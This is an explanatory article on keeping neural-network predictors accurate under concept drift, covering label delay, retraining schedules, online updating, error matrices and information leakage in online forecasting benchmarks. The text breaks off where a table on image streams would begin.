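# Keeping neural-network predictors accurate on drifting data: online updating, retraining schedules and late labels

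## What drift is and how a predictor can be kept current

A predictor is a program that uses recorded facts to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a card payment is fraudulent, or how much bread a shop will sell tomorrow. Many predictors are neural networks, which learn from past cases with known outcomes. When the world changes, those cases become less representative of new ones, and the network's accuracy falls. Researchers call this problem concept drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) traces the term to a 1986 paper by Schlimmer and Granger. The obvious remedy is to retrain the network on newer cases, but this takes longer than it sounds, mostly because the outcomes of those cases must be known first.

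### One prediction, from application to update

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applications, and someone applies on 1 March 2024. The input, x, is a list of numbers such as income, existing debts and missed payments. The network combines them using its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, and outputs 0.04, an estimated 4% chance of default. The bank lends the money.

The bank has to wait to learn whether a borrower defaults. According to VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* (2017), scores built on American credit-bureau files estimate the chance that a person will fall at least 90 days behind on some obligation within 24 months. The *Capital Requirements* text in UK legislation also uses a 90-day threshold for default, and includes borrowers whom the lender thinks unlikely to pay in full. The training data also span 24 months. FICO's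 *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* describes how the company takes the inputs from one snapshot of a person's credit file and the outcome from a second snapshot 24 months later.

So the outcome of the March 2024 loan, its label y, is complete on 1 March 2026. Those 24 months are the label delay. A bank that makes 1,000 loans a month has about 24,000 predictions without complete labels at any time. Some labels never arrive. FICO found that only 18.8% of people with a debt collection or similar negative record on file, but no earlier credit account, built up enough repayment history in the next 24 months to be classified.

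Once the label is in, the bank can compare it with the prediction and train on the pair. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, reduce the cycle to three steps, which they call predict, diagnose and update. If L_t is the model at time t, the update is

L_{t+1} = train((x_t, y_t), L_t)

and the new model takes the next input. Late labels push the update back without changing this logic.

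Putting the new weights into service also takes time. The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is unenforceable and mainly concerns banks with over $30 billion in assets, describes validation as generally coming before a model's first use. Suppose the deployment latency, the time needed for training and checking, is two months. A retrain that starts on 1 March 2026 can use complete labels only for loans made up to March 2024, and the new model goes live on 1 May 2026. Its staleness, the age of its newest training data, is 26 months on that first day. If the bank keeps the model for a year, staleness reaches 38 months.

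Loan outcomes take a long time to become known. A shop, by contrast, learns its food sales at the next time step, as Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama point out in *An overview of concept drift applications*. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the wait for labels at several days for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and years for some clinical outcomes.

### What changes when data drift

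Write P(x) for how often each kind of input turns up, and P(y given x) for the chance of each outcome for a given input. Multiplied together they describe the whole stream of cases:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y given x)

Either factor can change. If the bank starts advertising at universities, applications from people with short credit histories might triple. An applicant with a particular income and particular debts is as likely to repay as before, but more applicants are of a kind the bank has seen less often. This is covariate shift, in which P(x) changes and P(y given x) stays the same. If rents jump instead, people with the same income and debts might default more often than they used to. This change in P(y given x) is concept drift in the strict sense.

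Papers define "concept drift" differently. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, use it for any change in P(x, y), and call a change in P(y given x) "real" drift and a change in P(x) "virtual" drift. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, uses the term only for changes in P(y given x), which is more useful for anyone who has to wait for labels.

Covariate shift can still reduce accuracy, because a network estimates P(y given x) well only where it had plenty of training data. Khan and Sadaoui give the example of a weather model trained on autumn data that starts to receive winter readings. The physics hasn't changed, but few of the model's training examples resemble the new readings.

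The practical difference lies in what an operator can see. The bank can count student applications the same week. Changes in P(y given x) typically need labelled data to detect, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes, and for the bank that means waiting for repayments or defaults. Žliobaitė argued in 2010 that the distinction is not essential in practice, because Bayes' rule ties the two together:

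P(y given x) = P(x given y) · P(y) / P(x)

A change in the overall default rate changes an applicant's chance of default, even if defaulters and payers each look the same as before. Suppose a type of applicant is twice as common among defaulters as among payers. If 5% of all borrowers default, Bayes' rule gives this type a 9.5% chance of default; if a recession raises the overall rate to 10%, the chance rises to 18.2%. But Žliobaitė's framework assumes that every label arrives at the next time step. When labels take two years to arrive, it matters a good deal which changes show up in the inputs and which can be detected only from the labels.

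Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept drift also depends on which inputs the bank recorded. If local rents were one of them, part of the jump in defaults would count as covariate shift, because the network would be receiving high-rent cases, which it might already have been trained on from another city. A fair amount of concept drift is probably caused by variables missing from x.

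Some changes call for no adaptation. Random noise is not drift, and Žliobaitė also excludes fully predictable seasonality. A model can learn from the calendar that ice-cream sales peak every summer, but the peak starts at a different time each year, which makes it a drift problem. If a broken feed starts reporting every income as zero, errors rise much as they would under drift, but Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) stress in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that adapting to such a fault is a mistake, because the relation the model should learn has not changed.

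### Abrupt, gradual and recurring drift

Drift also differs in how it unfolds. In abrupt drift, one relation replaces another at a single point in time. Gama and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration, so that the same reading now corresponds to a different true value. The start of the COVID-19 pandemic caused similar drift for models of consumer behaviour.

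In gradual drift, the old and new relations overlap for a while. For example, a person who has been reading news about houses to live in becomes interested in holiday homes, but keeps going back to the old topic for some weeks. The first few examples of the new relation look just like noise. Some authors use a separate name, incremental drift, for a change through many small intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out.

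In recurring drift, an old relation comes back, as happens with fashion and with spending before the holidays. The return may not follow a regular schedule, but it can make old data useful again, which is a problem for any method that discards them.

Whether drift is gradual or abrupt depends on how often the model is updated. A change that takes three weeks is gradual for a model updated daily and abrupt for one replaced every quarter.

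### Four ways of running a model

An operator can leave the model unchanged (a frozen model), replace it on a fixed schedule (periodic retraining), replace it when an alarm goes off (triggered retraining), or keep adjusting its weights in small steps as labels arrive (online updating). The alarm may be a limit on the recent error rate or a drift detector, which is a statistical test for whether recent results differ from earlier ones.

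All four can be placed on one timeline. Dasari describes retraining as a sequence: a decision at time t, a training period, a deployment period, and then predictions from the new model. The old model keeps serving until then. For example, a card-fraud model might have a label delay of 10 days and a deployment latency of 5 days when fraudsters switch to a new trick on day 100. A calendar schedule that retrains every 30 days would start its next retrain on day 120. An alarm would need four days of bad results before it fired, and online updates would go straight into service.

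| Way of running the model | First weights in service that reflect the new trick | Days of the new trick in their training data | Staleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | never | none | grows by a day every day |
| Periodic retraining | day 125 | 10 | 15 days at release, 45 just before the next release |
| Triggered retraining | day 119 | 4 | 15 days at release, then grows until the next alarm |
| Online updating | day 110 | the first day's, then one more each day | 10 days |

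No method helps before day 110, because no labels from after the change arrive until then. Retraining on an alarm is six days faster than retraining on a schedule, but its model has only four days of data on the new trick to learn from. How well scheduled retraining works depends on the luck of when the fraudsters switch. If they had switched on day 109, the retrain on day 120 would have included only one day of the new trick, and the next model would have gone live on day 155. Online updating starts earliest, but one day of small updates may barely change the predictions.

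The four can also be combined. Dasari notes that many deployments make small updates after each example and also run full retrains. Khan and Sadaoui distinguish active methods, which wait for an alarm before updating, from passive methods, which keep updating with or without one. They consider passive methods useful for slow drift but time-consuming.

### What an update does to the weights

Suppose the loan network gave 0.04 and the borrower defaulted. A formula called the loss turns the miss into a number. For yes-or-no outcomes the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened: here −ln 0.04, about 3.2. Had the borrower repaid, it would have been −ln 0.96, about 0.04. The gradient is a list that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. A gradient step moves every weight a little in the direction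 that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − η · gradient

The learning rate η is a small number that the operator picks. With this loss and the usual output formula, the gradient is proportional to the prediction minus the outcome, which is 0.04 − 1 = −0.96 for the default and 0.04 − 0 = 0.04 for a repayment. The unexpected default therefore moves the weights 24 times as far as the expected repayment would have. Such updates let the network adapt to a change, but they also make it fit noise, since a borrower who defaulted through bad luck alone changes the weights in exactly the same way.

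Training from scratch starts with random weights and takes many gradient steps over shuffled past examples. Online updating starts from the current weights and takes one or a few steps for each new batch of labels. A higher learning rate lets the predictor adapt to change faster but makes its predictions less stable.

Training only on the newest data can also damage predictions for cases missing from it. For example, the same weights may score both car loans and mortgages. If this spring's labels all come from mortgages, a few thousand steps on them can ruin the scores for car loans, even though nothing about car loans has changed. This is catastrophic forgetting, which Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Machine Learning*, define as the loss of earlier learning when new data come in. They add that it is generally not a concern in traditional training on a fixed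 data set. Some forgetting is desirable, because after concept drift the old relation is wrong and the network should lose it. But a gradient step on new data does not distinguish outdated relations from those that merely haven't come up lately.

The common remedy is replay. The operator keeps a buffer of older labelled examples and mixes some into every training step, say 32 old ones with 32 new ones, so that the loss includes errors on old cases. One way to fill the buffer is reservoir sampling, which Gama and colleagues describe. Once the buffer holds k examples, the i-th example to arrive enters with probability k/i and replaces a random one. In a buffer of 10,000, the millionth example has a 1% chance of entering. This rule gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer.

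That evenness is a drawback after concept drift. If examples have arrived at a steady rate for three years and the relation changed a month ago, about 35 of every 36 stored examples predate the change, and training on those whose labels no longer fit moves the weights back towards the old relation. Keeping only the newest examples avoids this, but when holiday shopping starts again, a three-month buffer holds nothing from the previous December.

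### Short-term degradation

Short-term degradation is a loss of accuracy that later reverses, at least in part. It takes three forms. Accuracy can decline between updates as the model ages. It can fall after a sudden change and stay low until new labels arrive, as it did for the fraud model between day 100 and day 110. Finally, the update itself can reduce accuracy. Sadeghian and colleagues observe that a retrained model sometimes performs worse than the one it replaced, and that the problem is worst when the retraining data are corrupt. A network can also lose accuracy sharply when it starts training on new data and then recover, which is called the stability gap. Short-term degradation can still last a long time where labels are late. They take ten days to arrive for the card model and up to two years for the loan model.

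A remedy for one form of accuracy loss can make another worse. Updating every day instead of every month leaves less time for accuracy to fall, but it gives thirty times as many chances to release a bad set of weights. Discarding old data quickly helps the model catch up once labels from a sudden change come in, but Gama and colleagues note in general terms that it also raises the risk of capturing noise. In quiet periods, the updates themselves then reduce accuracy. An operator can guard against a bad update by first trying the new model on a small share of traffic. But Sadeghian and colleagues point out that accuracy can be measured only up to the newest labels. With a ten-day label delay, the trial has no results for its first ten days, while most customers still get the old model. For the loan bank, a trial scored on complete labels would take more than two years.

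## Measuring how fast a frozen model loses accuracy

An operator can find out how quickly a frozen model loses accuracy before deploying one. To do this, they train a model using only what was known at some past date and score it on everything that came afterwards. Repeating this for several past dates gives a table of errors that shows how quickly models get worse and how much a newer one would have helped.

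### The error matrix

The first step is to cut the history into periods by date. A random split won't do, because it puts cases from the same week into both the training and the test data, which hides the drift. The operator then trains one model on the data up to the end of each period i and tests it on every later period j. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the result as

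pe_{i,j} = average loss of model i on the data from period j, for i ≤ j

If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, this is the error rate. They then forecast the missing entries and use them to decide whether a retrain is worth its cost. A later section covers that decision.

The entries with i = j need test cases from a period that the model also trained on, so some of that period's data must be kept out of training. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, hold back 30% of each period. They also train every model three to five times from different random starting points and average the scores, because scores from two training runs on the same data can differ enough to be mistaken for ageing.

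Here is an invented matrix for four quarters, with error rates in percent:

| Trained on data through | Tested on Q1 | Tested on Q2 | Tested on Q3 | Tested on Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 10 | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Q2 | – | 10 | 15 | 14 |
| Q3 | – | – | 13 | 12 |
| Q4 | – | – | – | 10 |

Each row shows how one model's error rate changes over time. The Q1 model starts at 10% and reaches 16% by the fourth quarter. The models in a column are all tested on the same cases, so comparing them shows how much a newer model would have reduced errors. In Q4, replacing the Q1 model with the Q3 model would have cut the error rate from 16% to 12%.

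The 10% at the bottom of that column is unattainable in practice, because a model serving in Q4 can't already have learned from Q4. If labels take a quarter to arrive, even the Q3 model isn't available at the start of Q4, and the gain shrinks to two points. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compare a frozen model with periodic retraining on batches of 50 malware samples. But they score each retrained model on the last 20 samples of the batch whose first 30 it trained on, so these scores are diagonal entries, like the 10% above. They also tune each model's settings on its test samples, and describe the result as an upper bound rather than a realistic procedure.

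Training the model in row i on labels that arrived after the end of period i can also distort the matrix, because the model then uses information that wasn't available at the time (the next section covers this leakage). Differences in training set size can distort it too. If each model trains on all the history up to its date, as in Holzinger and Colletti's study, later models have more data as well as newer data. That is fine for an operator who plans to retrain that way, but to measure the effect of freshness alone, every model should get the same number of training examples.

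### Ageing or a harder task?

The first row of the matrix looks odd. The model seems to age by five points in Q3 and then recover a little in Q4. The Q3 column explains why: even the model trained on Q3 gets 13% wrong there, against 10% for the other models in their own quarters. Q3 was a hard quarter for everybody. Subtracting the diagonal entry of each column removes this effect:

ageing of model i by period j = pe_{i,j} − pe_{j,j}

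For the Q1 model this gives 0, 2, 4 and 6 points, an increase of two points per quarter. Three points of the seven-point rise between Q1 and Q3 occurred because Q3 was harder to predict, and retraining would not have removed them.

An operator who watches only one frozen model's live error rate has a single row and can't make this subtraction. Regol and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier method for scheduling retraining, which assumes that the task's difficulty stays constant. Real tasks sometimes get harder. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) describes a stretch of years in a collection of American school-yearbook portraits when men's appearance changed drastically and a continually updated classifier lost accuracy, however quickly its labels arrived.

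The matrix also helps distinguish drift from other causes of error. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that poor generalisation or a run of noisy data can also lower accuracy, though researchers often take the drop as proof of drift. Poor generalisation should already show on the diagonal, and noise in a test period should raise the errors of every model in that period's column.

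Single-number summaries lose some of this detail. Holzinger and Colletti define decay as the gap between the average diagonal entry and the average later entry. In the invented matrix, that gap is 14.3 − 10.75, or about 3.6 points. The average ageing after subtraction is lower, at 3.3, because the hard quarter accounts for two of the six later entries but only one of the four diagonal ones. They also plot accuracy against the model's age, averaged over all training dates. Here that would give error rates of 10.75, 13, 15.5 and 16%. The last figure comes from a single cell, so the flattening after two quarters is weak evidence that ageing nearly stops. With so few periods, subtracting column by column is safer.

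### Scoring a model that keeps learning

A model under online updating has no fixed version to put in a row. The usual method is prequential evaluation, which *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction* (2026) credits to the statistician Dawid. The model first predicts each example, the operator records whether the prediction was right, and only then does the model train on it. If a_t is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the running accuracy after t examples is

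A_t = ((t − 1) · A_{t−1} + a_t) / t

The running average reacts slowly. If a model gets 90% of 10,000 examples right and then only half of the next 500, its running average is still 88%. It's better to plot the accuracy over the last few hundred examples as well.

The standard version assumes that each outcome is known before the next case comes up. The student predictions are made a week ahead, so their outcomes aren't known that soon. The framework therefore waits for each outcome before training on it, and uses the same model for all predictions made at the same time.

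A prequential score means little without a baseline. One baseline is the starting model, frozen and run over the same stream. The difference between the two scores is the effect of updating. The other baseline is a trivial guess from recent labels, which has matched or beaten many adaptive methods.

The best-known case is the Electricity data set, which has 45,312 half-hourly records from the power market of New South Wales. The task is to predict whether the price goes up or down, and "down" is right 58% of the time. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, tried predicting that each label would be the same as the last. This was right 85% of the time, because prices rise and fall in long runs. If successive labels were independent, it would have been right 0.58² + 0.42² = 51% of the time. Žliobaitė also ran ten adaptive classifiers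 and collected 17 published results, and only two of the classifiers and six of the published results did better than repeating the last label.

False alarms from a drift detector can even raise accuracy on the Electricity data. Suppose a predictor ignores the inputs, guesses the most common label since its last restart, and restarts whenever a random alarm goes off. With no alarms, it scores 58%. With an alarm after every example, it always repeats the last label and scores 85%. In between, more false alarms mean higher accuracy, so a high score on Electricity is no evidence that a method detects drift. *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data* (Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues, 2015) reports that the Kappa statistic, a common correction for chance agreement, also fails to expose poor classifiers when labels depend on earlier labels.

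Repeating the last label can still be a good forecast, and an operator should use the last price movement if it really is known in time. But it is a mistake to credit the result to adaptation. Researchers still use the Electricity dataset. *AIBL* (2026), a paper on a method that predicts from stored examples, chooses the method's settings on earlier records and then scores the method prequentially on the last 35,312, which at least keeps the test records out of the tuning.

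### Bursts of similar labels

Image researchers had the same problem with neural networks. They had been judging online updating by "online accuracy", the prequential score on the next few examples. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested this score with a "blind" classifier, which gets no image and guesses the most common of the last k labels. On CGLM, a stream of 460,000 landmark photos in 10,788 classes, it was right 50% of the time with k = 1, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. On CLOC, where the task is to match 39 million photos to 713 places, it reached 17% with k = 10. Photos of the same place evidently tend to arrive together, so recent labels help predict the next one.

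OverAdapt, a network built to exploit the bursts, trains only its final layer, and only on the newest examples. Its online accuracy was 82% on CGLM, more than 30 points above the best existing method, and 27% on CLOC. At the end of the stream, it scored only 5% and 1% on held-out images from the whole period. A full network trained on random samples of all past images had much lower online accuracy, 34% and 14%, but scored 42% and 18% on the held-out images. Choosing a replay buffer by online accuracy would therefore have favored OverAdapt, despite its much lower accuracy on the held-out images.

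Their proposed replacement is near-future accuracy. Instead of the next example, the model has to predict one that comes S places later:

a_t = 1 if the model trained up to example t is right about example t + 1 + S, otherwise 0

S is the smallest gap between training and testing at which the blind classifier does no better than random guessing, which was 256 photos for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC. A larger gap would allow real drift between training and testing. On this measure, the networks trained only on the newest examples scored about 70 points lower on CGLM than before. Those trained on random past samples scored about the same as before, which put them well ahead.

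Later papers have taken up the criticism without settling it. The survey *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024) lists near-future accuracy among its measures. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* acknowledges that images of one category come in bursts, and that a model can overfit to the labels without using the images, but still reports online accuracy as a well-established measure. *Kalman Filter for Online Classification of Non-Stationary Data* (2023), which isn't a reply to Hammoud and colleagues, treats such bursts, like the rush of photos from one place during a big sports event, as real changes in the data that a good online learner should follow.

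Which view is right depends on when the labels arrive. A model that has learned from photos up to number t and has to predict photo t + 1 + S is in the same position as a deployed model with a label delay of S photos. If labels arrive within seconds, there's no reason to ignore the useful information in a burst, but if they arrive after the burst is over, online accuracy includes a benefit that no user would get. So an operator should probably set S to the real label delay, regardless of how the blind classifier scores there. The trivial baseline should also repeat only the newest label that would have arrived by then.

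### Inputs can drift without doing harm

Drift in the inputs can be measured before the labels arrive, but accuracy does not always fall with it. Dasari found a counterexample in the IEEE-CIS fraud data, which contains 590,000 transactions with 428 recorded features, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Dasari split the data at the midpoint and compared each feature before and after with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 190 features had shifted, yet accuracy either did not fall or fell only at some time offsets.

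Chance can't explain 190 shifts, as 428 tests at that threshold should produce less than one false positive. But the shifts may be small, because with 295,000 transactions on each side, a gap of about half a percentage point is statistically significant. A feature can also shift a lot without affecting predictions if the network gives it little weight or has already trained on plenty of cases in the new range. An operator who retrained whenever the inputs shifted would have retrained often for no benefit.

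The error rate was also noisy because there were so few frauds. In 51 of 54 trial configurations, this noise led the drift detector ADWIN to use up its entire retraining allowance on false alarms before the drift point.

To compare retraining policies, Dasari looked for data sets that passed three checks. The task had to be learnable, the data had to shift over time, and the shift had to reduce a deployed model's accuracy in at least three separately constructed streams, so that the result didn't depend on one lucky choice of dates. Of five candidates, only the network-intrusion records and LendingClub loans passed. IEEE-CIS failed the accuracy-loss check. The Kelmarsh wind farm records had too few usable years, and these were too close together for independent comparisons; six ways of defining the labels didn't help. The pump-sensor readings were too easy to predict, with accuracy above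 99.97% both before and after Dasari added artificial drift.

Dasari suspects that this failure rate is typical, and that some published results on drift partly reflect unsuitable data. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* offers some support for this. It reviewed more than 150 stream-learning papers and found that they relied on about 15 real data sets. One of these data sets is a million poker hands in no meaningful order, so it cannot contain drift.

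However, if researchers use these checks to keep only data on which frozen models get worse, their studies can compare remedies but can't show how often one is needed. An operator whose data fails the third check learns that the model may not need retraining for now.

### Measured rates

Some frozen models lose very little accuracy over time. *RegimeFormer* (2026) describes a protein model tested, without updates, on laboratory assays released after its training data. The rank correlation between its predictions and the measurements changed by −0.006 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.007, although it rose on some assays and fell on others. This isn't very surprising, because proteins follow the same chemistry from year to year.

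Holzinger and Colletti's matrices cover things that people change. One task is to tell male from female students in 37,921 yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013. Convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, averaged about 93% accuracy in the period they were trained through and 79% in later years. A small, simple network without that design lost only 7.1 points, but it started at 69% and fell to 62%. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models which fit their own period best tend to lose accuracy fastest, and recommend considering the time between retrains when choosing a design. That's sensible for long gaps, since the accuracy curves eventually cross. But the convolutional networks still averaged 17 points higher in later years, so a low rate of decay is a poor reason to choose a model.

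Their figures for text are smaller. Models that sort research papers into seven subjects mostly lost about three points on a ranking score that started at 97 or 98. But all these models used RoBERTa, a language network published in 2019, to turn words into numbers. A model "trained through 2005" therefore relied on a network that had already learned much later vocabulary, which probably makes the decay look milder than it would have been for a real 2005 model. On Amazon reviews, one family of networks' error in predicting star ratings rose by up to 0.128 on average, from about 0.7. The rise was 0.242 for the earliest training dates because those models were tested on the most years after training, so average decay figures from histories of different lengths aren't comparable.

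*Temporal Generalization* (2025) compares a language model trained once on news from January 2012 with another updated every month. On later months, the old model's perplexity was about 30% higher. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word or piece of a word, so the old model's average loss was higher by about ln 1.3, or 0.26. Because both models were tested on the same months, a harder news month can't explain the gap by itself.

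For advertising there is a figure from a working system. Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, tested a network that the Russian search company Yandex uses to help predict clicks. A version six months old lost 3.40 percentage points of gain compared with the newest one. The gain is defined as

ΔNLL = (L_prod − L) / C · 100%

where L_prod is the logarithmic loss of Yandex's existing click predictor, L is its loss once the network's prediction is added as an input, and C is the number of clicks in the test data. So the 3.40 points are neither accuracy nor revenue. They mean that the old version saved 0.034 less loss per click. The version in production gained 11.7 points on search ads in another test. If the fresh network in the ageing test was about that good, six months cost it over a quarter of its contribution.

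Ovchinnikov and colleagues also measured the effect of stale inputs. The network condenses each user's history into a stored list of numbers, and the loss from using five-day-old lists was only 0.38 points. They conclude that regular retraining matters much more than refreshing the lists quickly. Per day of delay, though, the loss from old lists was about four times the loss from old weights, 0.08 points against 0.02. The advice works for Yandex because it recomputes every user's list at least once a week, which limits the loss from old lists.

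## Measuring what late labels cost

When labels arrive late, operators take longer to discover that a predictor is failing, and every update trains it on older data. An operator measuring these effects should first find out what causes the delay, because money can shorten only some delays.

### Where the delay comes from

In forecasting, the label delay is the forecast horizon. Nobody can fully check a forecast of the next 24 hours of electricity demand until those 24 hours have passed.

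Other labels are late because people have to produce them. An annotator can label a photo as soon as they see it, so hiring more annotators shortens the delay. Medical labels often need both time and staff. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* gives the example of recovery after surgery, where doctors need to check many patients over several weeks before they can label the data as recovery or complications.

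Some outcomes take a long time, like the 24 months for a loan. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (Awad and Sengar, 2026) also lists card fraud, which is discovered through chargebacks (payments reversed after the cardholder disputes them), and advertising, where a purchase may follow long after the click. These delays vary from case to case and often depend on the outcome itself. If cardholders report most frauds within ten days, but the bank counts an undisputed payment as legitimate only after 60, then every labelled payment from the last 60 days is a fraud. A network trained only on those labels would learn to block every payment.

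Finally, some labels never arrive because the prediction prevented the outcome. A bank doesn't find out whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent, or whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. If customers start making honest purchases at a shop that the network associates with fraud, the network will keep blocking them because it gets no labels showing that the purchases are legitimate. The usual remedy is to let a small random share through. Suppose the network flags 1,000 payments a day and the bank lets through a random 1% of them, or about 300 a month. If 90 of those turn out to be legitimate, the bank has let through 210 frauds to learn that about 30% of the flags were mistakes, give or take five percentage points.

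Where an operator can pay for faster labels, a random sample is enough to estimate the recent error. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, draw cases uniformly at random from a recent window, request their labels, and compute

upper bound on recent error = error in the sample + margin

For a single check at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln 20 / (2n)) for n labels, or 8.7 percentage points for 200 labels. Lamaakal and colleagues need a wider margin because their bound has to hold at every check. The labels must be a random sample, not just the first to arrive, which were all fraud in the 60-day example.

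### The newest complete example

Call the value of a series at step t v_t. At each step the network receives a window of past values, X_t, and forecasts the next H values, Y_t. Zhao and Shen (2025), in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, illustrate the delay with H = 3. At step 5, the network has to forecast v_6, v_7 and v_8. These are the examples it might train on first:

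| Forecast made at step | Values it covers | Complete at step | Usable at step 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | v_3, v_4, v_5 | 5 | yes |
| 3 | v_4, v_5, v_6 | 6 | no |
| 4 | v_5, v_6, v_7 | 7 | no |

The newest complete example is three steps old at this and every later step. In general, at step t, it is (X_{t−H}, Y_{t−H}). *When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (2026) states the same rule as an inequality: a forecast made at step s provides feedback at step t only if s + H ≤ t.

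A network that forecasts one step at a time and feeds each forecast back as input avoids most of this delay. It needs only the next value as a label, so its newest training example is one step old. But its errors build up over a long horizon, and Zhao and Shen cite studies in which forecasting all H values at once was usually more accurate.

### Leakage in forecasting benchmarks

For several years, researchers tested online forecasting methods without this delay. The best-known examples are two systems built to adapt quickly, FSNet, from *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2022), and *OneNet* (2023), both explained in a later section. Zhao and Shen found that both systems' official code updates the network on (X_{t−1}, Y_{t−1}) just before it forecasts Y_t. With H = 1 this is legitimate because the previous value is already known. With H = 3, the update at step 5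 uses v_5, v_6 and v_7, which include two of the three values the network is about to forecast. With H = 24, the update uses 23 of the 24.

Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, describe the same fault in terms of the forecast. If enough time has passed for the last training example to be complete, only the last step of the next "forecast" is still in the future.

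Zhao and Shen measured how much this matters. They trained FSNet, OneNet and PatchTST, a forecasting network of the Transformer type, on the first 20% of each of five data sets. The networks then forecast the rest of the data at every step, with one gradient step on one example before each forecast. In one version that example was the newest allowed one, (X_{t−H}, Y_{t−H}), and in the other it was the forbidden (X_{t−1}, Y_{t−1}). The rest of the set-up was the same, except that Zhao and Shen tried FSNet and OneNet with and without a step that normalises the inputs, and reported the lower error for each version. These are the mean squared errors on ETTh2, hourly readings from electricity transformers, at H = 24:

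| Network | Frozen | Updated on the allowed example | Updated on the forbidden example | Increase without leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSNet | 3.156 (plain TCN) | 3.079 | 0.687 | 348% |
| OneNet | 3.156 (plain TCN) | 2.965 | 0.532 | 457% |
| PatchTST | 2.880 | 2.092 | 1.664 | 26% |

FSNet and this version of OneNet build on TCN, a simpler convolutional network. With leakage, FSNet seems to cut the frozen TCN's error by 78%, but without leakage it cuts the error by 2% and does slightly worse than the frozen TCN at horizons of 48 and 96. *Act Now* (2024), which discovered the leakage independently, also warns that online updating can make forecasts worse once the leakage is removed.

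Zhao and Shen report an average increase in error of 107% across all data sets and horizons, but the plain average of the 45 increases in their results is about 180%. The average was 52% for PatchTST, 111% for FSNet and 378% for OneNet. OneNet was the best of the three with leakage, but without it OneNet was the worst on two of the five data sets, and PatchTST was the best overall. Zhao and Shen attribute OneNet's drop to its large number of weights, which makes it easier to overfit a single new example.

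They read the gap as evidence of concept drift during the H steps between the training example and the forecast, but drift is probably only part of the explanation. Suppose the relation between past and future temperatures never changes, but tomorrow afternoon happens to be unusually hot. Only the forbidden example contains that fact, so the network would gain from training on it even without drift. The test therefore measures the effect of seeing the answers together with the effect of fresher data. Comparing the newest allowed example with an example H steps older would measure the effect of delay more cleanly, since neither overlaps with the forecast.

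The gap also depends on the error metric. Mean absolute error gives large misses less weight, and by that measure FSNet's increase on ETTh2 at H = 24 is 51% rather than 348%, and PatchTST's is 5% rather than 26%. On the electricity-consumption data, PatchTST shows no increase. Zhao and Shen suspect that online updating mainly helps in rare, extreme stretches where a frozen network is far off. If so, late labels matter most to operators for whom a few large misses do serious harm.

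Online updating still helped PatchTST. With allowed updates, it beat its frozen version in all 15 combinations of data set and horizon, by 27% on ETTh2 at H = 24 but by less than 1% on road traffic at the same horizon. Switching from FSNet to PatchTST helped more than updating FSNet, since even a frozen PatchTST beat FSNet with allowed updates in every combination.

The OneNet paper acknowledges in an appendix that the true values may not be available for H rounds, and repeats its tests with delayed feedback. Every method got worse, and at H = 48 FSNet fell behind a simple TCN on some data sets, but OneNet still performed best. According to Zhao and Shen, this test makes one forecast every H steps and waits for those steps to pass before making the next. *EPOC* (2026) uses the same kind of design, with consecutive blocks of 24 steps. This design avoids leakage but suits only operators who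 forecast that way, such as a power company that plans once a day. Zhao and Shen object that forecasters commonly issue a new forecast at every step. Blocks also leave far fewer forecasts to score, about 540 instead of about 13,000 on the test part of ETTh2 at H = 24.

Scores published before 2024 therefore need checking. In *Addressing Concept Shift in Online Time Series Forecasting*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier benchmarks for overlapping targets and add a test with delayed feedback. Zhang also led the OneNet paper. Their main results still list FSNet at 0.687 on ETTh2, exactly the figure Zhao and Shen give for the forbidden update. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) are stricter in *Unmix Drift*, allowing only examples that are complete at the time of the forecast in all 45 combinations of network, data set and horizon that they test.

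### Image streams with delays of up to 100 steps

When people supply the labels, researchers can vary the delay freely, including down to zero, without giving away any answers. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* does this with ResNet-18, a standard image network, on four streams. At each step the network classifies a batch of 64 or 128 new images, then receives the labels of the batch from d steps earlier and trains on them, along with stored older examples. The loss of accuracy compared with immediate labels, in percentage points, was:

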